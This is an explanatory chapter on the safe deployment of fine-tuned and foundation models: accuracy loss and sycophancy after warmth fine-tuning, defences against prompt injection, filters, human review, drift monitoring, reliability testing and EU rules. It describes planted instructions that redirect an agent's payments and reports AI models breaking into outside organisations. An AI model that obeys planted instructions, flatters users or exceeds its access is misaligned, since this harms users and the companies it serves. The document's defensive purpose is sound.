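Fine-tuning can make a language model less accurate even when the training data is only meant to change its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 3,667 pairs of messages.

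The researchers then compared each model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates rose on all four, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medical questions. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the average increase was 7.43 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

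To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Warm replies were also shorter, but after adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points. Warmth itself is therefore probably the cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

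Standard tests would mostly have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

More recently, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 language models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or nutrition with their originals, and found that scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The nutrition models estimated the contents of a meal with about half the original error, but one also gave a carbohydrate figure for "Hello, world!", and the share of non-food messages that the models recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%.

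Their remedy needs no retraining. The fine-tuned model answers first, then the original model receives the question and that answer and writes the final reply. This method recognised 98.0% of non-food messages and kept most of the gain in nutrition estimates, but it requires running two models for every question.

### A before-and-after test

The original model is the natural control for a fine-tuned one, and engineers should score it before they change anything.

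1. Set aside ordinary task cases, shifted cases that resemble the expected change, and inputs outside the task. For a hospital, the shifted cases might be scans from another site. Split the shifted cases into one half for choosing settings and one for the final score.
2. Score the original model, both zero-shot and with a linear probe if possible. Also score a well-tuned traditional model trained on the same labelled data.
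3. Fine-tune with at least two learning rates, and keep the original weights.
4. Try α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and choose among all the versions using the first half of the shifted cases as well as the ordinary ones.
5. Compare the chosen version with the original and the traditional model on the second half, case by case.
6. Repeat the test after every new round of fine-tuning or change of base model.

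Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, case by case, makes small samples more informative. Suppose that on 400 shifted cases, fine-tuning makes 36 correct answers wrong and corrects 14 others. The net loss is 22 correct answers, or 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the traditional model does as well as the adapted model on the shifted cases, the adapted model has lost its advantage there, however well it does on ordinary cases. Two of the fully fine-tuned foundation models nearly lost theirs on the children's chest X-rays. If the original model beats the fine-tuned one on the shifted cases, fine-tuning has removed robustness that the original had, so averaging or gentler training is worth trying before abandoning the foundation model.

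Engineers who fine-tune a language model should also check how it responds to inputs outside the task. A traditional classifier has to assign one of its labels to every input, even a greeting. A language model fine-tuned to estimate the carbohydrates in meals has the same weakness if it answers a greeting with an estimate, and it costs more to run than the classifier.

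## Safeguards around the deployed model

Even a well-chosen and carefully fine-tuned model will make mistakes, and how much harm they do depends largely on the software and people around it. A company can limit what the model can do, try to catch errors before they take effect, and prepare to undo the ones it misses. Traditional models need some of these safeguards too, but a language model needs more because it accepts any text and may be able to use tools.

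For example, a company might receive 10,000 supplier invoices a month, in many layouts, and want a language model to read them. A misread figure can lead to a wrong payment. Each invoice also comes from an outsider, who may be trying to get more money than the company owes.

### Narrow uses and limited access

A traditional classifier can return only its own labels, and engineers can put a similar limit on a language model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a design in which the model turns a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to the latest order. The model never receives what the action returns, so an instruction hidden in the order record can't reach it. But the system can't help with anything outside the list of actions. Narrowing the model's uses also keeps it to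 the kinds of cases that people have tested, though it doesn't make the model more accurate on them.

Many agents need more freedom than this. Their owners can still follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its current task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels for applying it. The owner can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may use them, what it may enter (such as an amount or a recipient), how much data the tools return, and how much authority it can pass to another agent.

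An agent whose tools are restricted can still take many harmful actions. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, give the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing payment to a stranger. Both actions use the same tool, so a rule that only lists permitted tools has to allow both or neither.

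The team measured how much unneeded access such defences leave open on 97 office, banking and travel tasks. At each step, they offered the defence actions that the task did not need and recorded which ones it would have allowed. They gave each action a weight, from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people:

open access = total weight of unneeded actions allowed / total weight of unneeded actions offered

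The table gives the results in percent, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defence's decisions. The last column compares how many ordinary tasks the agent finished without the defence and with it.

| Defence | How it decides | Open access | Needed actions allowed | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | Allows every use of the listed tools | 35.5 | 100 | – |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | Judges each action | 30.1 | – | 92.4 → 89.0 |
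| AC4A | Writes one policy at the start | 11.1 | 71.5 | 85.6 → 50.5 |
| Progent | Updates its policy as results arrive | 10.3 | 90.2 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 9.0 | 70.0 | 86.6 → 64.9 |
| Permission Assistant | Judges each action | 8.1 | 96.1 | 85.6 → 74.2 |

Progent and AC4A left about the same amount of access open, but agents finished 88% of their tasks with Progent and 51% with AC4A. With a smaller model making the decisions, AC4A reduced task completion by 46 percentage points. A company should therefore measure lost work as well as blocked actions. The figures are too uncertain to rank the last four defences by open access, and the benchmark's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels for which actions a task needs.

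Sharma and colleagues also tried a list of exact permitted actions, written from the correct solutions. It left only 0.2% of the access open and still allowed 91% of the needed actions. The owner of a general assistant can't write such a list, because nobody knows the tasks in advance. But a company whose assistant only pays invoices can come close, with rules that allow payments only to accounts in its supplier register and only up to the purchase order's limit. These rules would still let through a wrong amount below the limit.

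### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Limiting an agent's access reduces what a planted instruction can do, while separation aims to keep the instruction from determining the agent's actions at all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

One way to follow the rule is to use two models. The first receives the user's request and plans the actions, but never reads outside text. The second reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's output under a name such as VAR1, which the first model can use in its plan without seeing the contents. CaMeL, one of the defences in the table, has the first model write the plan as a short program. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries,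 and emails the result to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't add another recipient.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied gathered text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trustworthy. A version of CaMeL that sends instructions and gathered text through separate channels also stopped these attacks.

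On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return, so it can't easily adjust to unexpected results. Most of the security benefit was for older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

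For the strongest models, that trade-off looks unfavorable. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better against an unprotected model. Separation limits what a successful attack can do, even when the attack completely misleads the model reading the text. That limit matters a lot for an agent that can move money, and much less for one that drafts summaries for a person to read.

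A related method, information-flow control, labels sensitive or untrusted data and blocks certain actions by any agent that has handled it. The labels tend to spread because anything an agent produces from labelled data gets the label too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricting sensitive tools to a few agents slowed the spread in simulations but couldn't prevent it. A working system also needs a safe way to remove labels, for example after software has confirmed that a value is just a number.

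### Filters

A filter is a set of rules or a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. It can block a request for help with a crime, or stop a reply that contains a customer's card number. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. They also report little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of these models. Fooling both the filter and the model is harder than fooling one, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that this gives no guarantee.

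False alarms often cause more everyday trouble than missed attacks. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 20 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages will flag 19 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, about 1,000 harmless messages a day will go unanswered. If staff check the alarms instead, they will spend almost all their time on harmless messages.

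The leading developers haven't solved this problem either. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, even though it is one of the companies with the most to gain from a release. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wrote that holding models back had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

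A misuse filter does nothing about honest mistakes. If the model reads an invoice total of $1,914 as $1,974, the output looks perfectly harmless.

### An invoice system, step by step

Ordinary software can catch many of those mistakes by checking whether an answer contradicts itself or the company's records. The following design combines these checks with a language model and a human reviewer.

1. The software gives each invoice to a separate run of the model, which has no tools and can't see any other invoice.
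2. The model fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number, the purchase order, each quantity and price, the tax and the total. The software rejects any entry of the wrong type, such as words in a number field.
3. Fixed rules check the sums, look for an earlier payment of the same invoice, and compare the order with the delivery record. The bank account comes from the supplier register and never from the invoice.
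4. If every rule passes and the amount is below a limit, the software schedules the payment for two days later.
5. All other invoices go to a person, who sees the original document and the rule that failed.
6. A few hundred of the invoices that passed also go to a person each month, chosen at random.

Suppose an invoice lists 12 chairs at $85 and 3 desks at $240, with printed line totals of $1,020 and $720. Tax of 10% brings the total to $1,914. If the model reads the desk price as $210, the calculated line total is $630, which doesn't match the printed $720, so the invoice goes to the reviewer. If the supplier charged for 12 chairs but delivered 10, the sums are still right, and the problem can be found only by checking the delivery record.

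An instruction planted in the invoice can achieve little. It could make the model fill in false figures, but a dishonest supplier could print false figures anyway. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about a system that uses an isolated model only to decide whether each file is an invoice.

The rules miss some errors. A misread invoice number doesn't affect any sum, and could let the same invoice through twice. If the supplier added up the bill wrongly, the model might write down the correct total instead of the printed one, and the rule would not catch the supplier's mistake. To detect this, the company can compare the model's total with the output of a simple text-recognition program that reads only the printed total. A traditional model can also help. For example, boosted trees can learn each supplier's usual amounts and flag unusual ones. Their errors are likely to differ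 from the language model's, whereas a second language model might make the same errors as the first.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model misreads something important on 3% of the 10,000 invoices, or 300 a month. The rules flag 270 of these and 400 invoices that are fine, so people review 670. If the reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, 54 remain, along with the 30 that the rules missed. The design might therefore reduce wrong payments from 300 a month to 84.

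At three minutes each, the reviews take about 34 hours a month. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours and leave 60 errors, assuming reviewers stayed as alert when only 3 invoices in 100 contained a mistake. The rules save more than 90% of the review time with a small loss in accuracy.

### How much do human reviewers catch?

In this example, the reviewers let through more errors than the rules do. Halving the share of errors that the rules miss would prevent 12 wrong payments a month, while halving the share that the reviewers miss would prevent 27. Companies often assume that a human check catches all the remaining errors, so they may never measure how many it misses.

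People tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call automation bias. Bengio and colleagues describe two forms of it, known from aviation and other monitoring jobs. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow wrong advice. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who labelled data with AI suggestions, people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions. A screen with a one-click "approve" button and a six-field correction form therefore encourages reviewers to approve wrong suggestions.

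Language models make human review harder because their wrong answers are often plausible and usually expressed without doubt. High volume also makes review less reliable, since tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. In a chat service with millions of users, people could not review every reply before it is sent.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began using AI support. This is a single before-and-after result, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. But any company that counts on its staff to take over when the model fails may face the same risk.

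The 2026 report lists several possible remedies, including making people accountable for their decisions, getting them to think slowly before they answer, and testing them for over-reliance. How useful these are depends heavily on the setting, according to the report. In the invoice system, the reviewer could type in the disputed figure from the original before seeing the model's version. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it means the reviewer reads the figure independently of the model.

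The company can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting invoices with known errors among the real ones. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because a misplaced decimal point is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong invoice number. The company must remove the planted invoices before anyone pays them.

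Human review works best when reviewers check a small number of cases and have a clear question to answer, such as "Is this price 210 or 240?" It works poorly when they are simply told to look over everything the model does. For the riskiest cases, the reviewer also needs information from outside the document. If a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, careful reading won't show whether the letter is genuine, but a call to the supplier's known phone number can.

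### Monitoring for drift

The figures above hold only while the invoices and the model stay roughly the same. Monitoring is meant to reveal when they no longer do, and the quickest thing to monitor is the input. Credit analysts often use the population stability index, which compares the mix of cases now with the mix in a reference period:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of cases of type i in the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the invoices used to be 70% digital files, 25% scans and 5% phone photographs, and are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The index is

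(−0.15 × −0.241) + 0 + (0.15 × 1.386) = 0.24

A common rule of thumb is to look into any index value above 0.1 and to treat one above 0.25 as a large change. The index doesn't show whether the change does any harm, since the model may read photographs perfectly well. It also misses a concept shift if the mix of inputs stays the same.

Outcomes are better evidence, but a lender has to wait for them. It should track the accuracy of both its predicted default rates and its ranking of borrowers, because only the predicted rates got worse in the earlier loan example.

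The invoice company gets faster signals from its own checks. If 6.7% of invoices normally fail a rule, about 34 of the 500 daily invoices will fail, with a standard deviation between 5 and 6. More than 50 failures in a day would be very unusual and worth investigating. The random sample of passed invoices can reveal errors that the rules can't detect, but it works slowly. With 30 errors among the 9,330 invoices that passed, a monthly sample of 300 would contain about one error, so even if the error rate doubled, the company would need many months of samples to notice.

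A rented model can also change without notice. To detect this, the company can send it the same 200 test invoices every morning. If the model usually reads 194 correctly and one day reads only 180, the invoices can't be the cause, so the company should suspect the model or its own software. The company needs to add new layouts to the test set from time to time, because the set can reveal problems only with the kinds of invoice it contains.

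### Falling back to the traditional model

An alarm helps only if the company has another model to use. The lender can keep its boosted trees running and switch back to them if the foundation model fails, changes or goes offline. This takes some computing and an analyst's time to keep the trees up to date. Scoring a sample of current applications with both models each month shows how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching.

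The invoice company's fallback might be an older program that reads fixed positions on the page for each regular supplier. Suppose it can handle 300 of the 500 daily invoices. At six minutes each, typing in the other 200 takes 20 hours, or a day's work for about three people. A company that has cut its invoice staff to one reviewer can't rely on this fallback, even if the old program still works. It could delay less urgent invoices during a short outage, but not for a month.

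Fallbacks tend to fail because they are neglected. A set of decision trees last refitted in 2013 may be worse than the faulty model it replaces, and a backup program may depend on the same cloud provider as the main one. Regular drills can expose both problems. Some jobs, such as handling open-ended customer requests, have no traditional substitute. For these, the alternatives are an earlier version of the model, if the provider still offers it, or a queue for human staff.

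### Making actions reversible

Some errors will take effect before anyone notices, so it matters whether the company can undo them. Sharma and colleagues gave an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of a harmless lookup. The ratio is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests focusing safeguards on actions that are hard to undo. To keep its actions reversible, an agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or change a copy of a database that somebody later merges with the original.

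Delaying a payment can leave time to cancel it. During the two-day hold in the invoice system, the software can compare the whole batch and stop two invoices for the same delivery that each looked fine alone. The supplier waits a little longer, and the company may lose a discount for early payment. The hold helps only if a person or program checks the invoices while it lasts.

Delay can't help once an agent has sent a customer list to a stranger, because nobody can recall the list. The company therefore has to rely on limited access and separation to protect confidential data.

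Sandboxing goes further by cutting the agent off from the outside world, for example by blocking its internet access or its ability to edit files. Bengio and colleagues consider this effective at limiting harm, but a sandboxed agent can't do any job that requires it to act directly. The invoice model can work in a sandbox because it only fills in a form.

### Reviewing incidents

Undoing a wrong payment corrects one case, and an incident review looks for others with the same cause. The review requires records of each input, the model version, the instructions, the output, the results of the rule checks and the name of anyone who approved the output. Saving the original output matters most with a language model, because rerunning the saved input may not reproduce the mistake.

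Records can also reveal failures that nobody has complained about. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in happened in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. To find rare and serious failures, a company needs to search all its records for specific signs, such as a connection to an unknown address.

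Reviews don't always lead to prompt disclosure. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Customers who depend on a supplier's model should therefore ask for a contractual deadline for reporting incidents and keep their own records in case the supplier misses it.

The invoice company might discover that it paid one supplier twice because the model read the letter O in an invoice number as a zero. It can search past payments for the same pattern, recover the money, and add a rule that treats the two characters as equal when checking for duplicates. It should also add the invoice to the 200 it sends to the model every morning, so it will notice if a later version still makes the mistake.

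## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

To decide whether to deploy a model, somebody has to compare its test results with a limit and a cost. For example, an insurer that receives 10,000 household claims a month might want a model to approve or reject them. The insurer could use boosted trees, which work from the fields on the claim form, or a language model that also uses the customer's letter.

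### Set the limits before the test

The insurer should first sort the possible failures by the harm they do, because a single error rate gives them all equal weight. Sending a claim to the wrong team wastes about €20 of staff time. Paying a large claim that the policy doesn't cover costs about €20,000. Emailing a customer's file to a stranger is even worse, because nobody can undo it.

Each type of failure then gets its own limit. The insurer might accept minor errors on 5% of claims and severe ones on 0.02%, or two a month. It wants no leaked files, but testing can't prove that the rate is zero, so the software has to make leaks impossible. In their review of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues count referring a case the system can't support as reliable behaviour. A model could stay within the error limits by referring too many claims, so the insurer also needs to set a minimum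 share that the model settles itself.

These limits apply to errors that take effect. The model itself may make more errors if people catch some of them:

limit for the model = limit for errors that take effect / (1 − share of errors people catch)

With a limit of 0.02% for severe errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see, the insurer gets these figures:

| Human review | Severe errors caught | Limit for the model |
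|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 80% | 0.1% |
| A random half | 40% | 0.033% |
| None | 0% | 0.02% |

A model that passes with full review may be unfit to run without it. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in actual use.

It is important to set the limit on severe errors before testing, because a tester who has already seen a rate of 0.08% can easily decide that 0.1% is a reasonable limit.

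### The rule of three

If the insurer tests n claims and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate p and independent claims, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

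p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If people review only half the claims, the insurer needs 9,000 such trials, and with no review it needs 15,000. It receives 15,000 claims in six weeks, but checking the model's answers at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass, even for a model well within the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the 1 in 1,000 limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 claims without a failure. A test of about 7,800 claims that allows up to three failures gives the same assurance, and this model would pass it 74% of the time.

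The tester has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. Suppose an engineer changes the prompt after each failed test and tries again on 3,000 new claims. If the changes do nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one test with no failures.

### Why 3,000 trials may be worth far fewer

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. The insurer might build its 3,000 test claims by taking 300 real ones and writing ten versions of each. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine too. A rough correction uses the same formula as the effective votes of a panel of models:

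effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each claim and ρ is the correlation between failures on them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. Running each of 300 claims ten times causes the same problem.

Failures in the field cluster too. Pan and colleagues used reports from driverless-car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019 to count how often cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. If the events had been independent, that trend would have been nearly twice its standard error. But the counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after correcting for this, the trend could not be distinguished from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response was to keep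 monitoring rather than report progress. At another company, Cruise, the rate fell by 7% a month, and that trend held up after the correction.

The same records show why a count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that its rate per mile was about one-seventh of Zoox's. A supplier's report of "only three incidents" is of little use to a buyer without the number of cases the system handled.

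Even 3,000 independent trials support the bound only for the kinds of claim tested, and more trials on the same kinds would not show how the model handles new ones. If a tenth of next year's claims are of a new kind, and the model makes severe errors on 2% of those, its overall rate will be at least 0.2%, twice the limit.

### Testing where severe errors can happen

Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of accelerated testing, which finds rare failures faster. A tester can run many more tasks than in normal use, make the inputs harder, or make the surroundings worse, for example by breaking a tool. Tests under harsh conditions can show how the system fails and whether its safeguards work, but they don't measure its failure rate in ordinary use.

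A tester can estimate the rate of severe errors by heavily testing one part of the normal workload. Suppose only claims above €10,000 can lead to a severe error, and these make up 2% of all claims. If the model makes no severe error on 300 of them, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 1% for large claims, or 0.02% for all claims. Getting the same bound from random claims would take 15,000 trials. Checking the 300 large claims takes 25 hours.

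The shortcut works only if small claims can't lead to severe errors. A model that misreads €900 as €90,000 would make a severe error on a small claim. To guard against this, the insurer could have ordinary software compare each payment with the amount on the form, and still test a random sample of small claims.

### When the more accurate model costs more

Now suppose the insurer knows both models' true error rates. The traditional model makes minor errors on 5% of claims and severe ones on 0.02%. The foundation model makes minor errors on 3% and severe ones on 0.06%. These are the monthly costs:

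| | Traditional model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 500 × €20 = €10,000 | 300 × €20 = €6,000 |
| Severe errors | 2 × €20,000 = €40,000 | 6 × €20,000 = €120,000 |
| Total | €50,000 | €126,000 |

The foundation model makes 306 errors and the traditional model makes 502, but the foundation model's errors cost two and a half times as much in total. Severe errors are 2% of its mistakes and account for 95% of that cost. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents do little harm while a few are catastrophic, so an average from a small test can miss most of the risk.

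The insurer doesn't need an exact price for a severe error. If it costs C, the two models cost the same when

10,000 + 2C = 6,000 + 6C, or C = €1,000

Above €1,000 the traditional model is cheaper, so it makes no difference to the choice whether the true figure is €10,000 or €30,000.

An ordinary test on 1,000 random claims could easily lead to the wrong choice, because the foundation model would probably score higher on accuracy and has a 55% chance of making no severe errors. On 300 large claims, it would make about nine severe errors, enough to reveal the problem.

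### How a safeguard can reverse the result

The insurer could have a person check all 200 or so large claims each month, at €15 each, or €3,000 in total. If this catches 90% of the severe errors, the foundation model's monthly cost drops from €126,000 to €21,000. That is well below the €50,000 for the traditional model without a check. But the insurer can add the same check to the traditional model, so a fair comparison includes it on both sides:

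| Severe errors caught | Traditional model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| No check | €50,000 | €126,000 |
| 90% | €17,000 | €21,000 |
| 97% | €14,200 | €12,600 |

The foundation model becomes cheaper only when the check catches more than 95% of severe errors. Few enough of its severe errors then get through that its lead on minor errors outweighs them. The result could also change if the check worked better on one model's mistakes than on the other's. Another option is to use both models and give the foundation model only the small claims.

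The insurer also needs evidence for the 97%. It can plant severe errors among the claims that reviewers check and apply the rule of three again. If reviewers catch all 100 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

### An invoice test in which the strongest model came last

The most capable model is not always the safe choice, though buyers often treat it as one. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by Rui Yang Teo, describes a test in which it was not. Teo and a co-author at MIT worked with a company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of AI agents to resolve invoice errors and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

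Of the 44 invoices, the premium combination resolved 91% without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure came from deciding whether two invoices were duplicates, which required weighing five competing rules at once. The strongest model gave hedged answers on borderline pairs that a weaker one flagged.

The sample is too small to rank the models, as Teo acknowledges. The premium combination failed on about four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved. If the two were equally good and differed on four invoices, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same one did better on all four. Even after a perfect score on 44 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% by the rule of three, or 700 invoices in every 10,000.

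The measure also doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Handing a borderline invoice to a person takes a few minutes, while paying a duplicate can cost the full amount of the invoice. A model that hands off more invoices could therefore resolve fewer and still cost less to run. Since all four combinations used foundation models, the test doesn't show whether a traditional system would have done better.

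It does give good reason to test the whole system rather than its parts. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, the reasoning model used about 68% more computation per invoice because it had to clean up the text first. One regional division of the company already processed 97% of its invoices without human intervention, while another processed only 67%, partly because of suppliers with several bank accounts and inconsistent tax treatment. A test on the first division's invoices would therefore be poor evidence of how the system would perform in the second.

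### Write down the case, and when it expires

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. This is a short document that states the claim, the evidence and the conditions under which the evidence holds. The insurer's might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Approve, reject or refer household claims |
| Operating conditions | Current policy forms; a person checks every claim above €10,000 |
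| Severe failure | Paying more than €10,000 that the policy doesn't cover |
| Limit | 0.02% of claims, after the human check |
| Evidence | 300 large claims, 3,000 random claims, 100 planted errors |
| Monitoring | Monthly sample of settled claims; new planted errors every quarter |
| Expires when | The model, prompt, tools or policy forms change |

Buyers of foundation models are most likely to neglect the last row. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that was tested, so after any change to a model, prompt or tool, someone should record the change and retest the affected parts. The cost of renting a model therefore includes repeating the tests each time the provider updates it.

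### What the law and the standards require

The EU's AI Act sets robustness rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that firms use for hiring or to judge a person's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Backup plans are one accepted way to achieve robustness. The article doesn't distinguish between foundation models and traditional ones, and it sets no numerical limits.

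The European Commission's *Article 9* page comes closer to the method described above. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Under draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

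None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and none of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* concerns Article 15. Systems on the market before these dates generally don't have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly. Replacing the foundation model inside a product might count as such a change.

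Providers will have little detailed guidance until the European standards appear. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can be legally presumed to comply, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the standards it has requested. But DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German project entry for the robustness standard, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for the accuracy standard.

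The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers robustness only for neural networks, so it does not apply to boosted trees. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to prove mathematically that a network has a property such as a stable output. Part 3 covers statistical tests. It was a draft in December 2025, and the British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), appeared in February 2026, so a buyer should check whether a final text has replaced the draft.

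The ISO/IEC draft tells organisations to set and justify their own thresholds before testing, to test combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, and to repeat the checks in operation, more often where the risk is higher. One of its methods counts a system as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. Read literally, this means that 100 trials without a failure would be enough to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, although the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. A careful tester would instead compare the upper bound on the failure rate with the threshold.

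In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks for language models, run them, and report the results. In a companion report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the models, and often give a more precise margin of error.

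These documents can improve the numbers used in a decision, but they don't specify an acceptable failure rate. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. The insurer therefore has to choose and defend the 0.02% itself.
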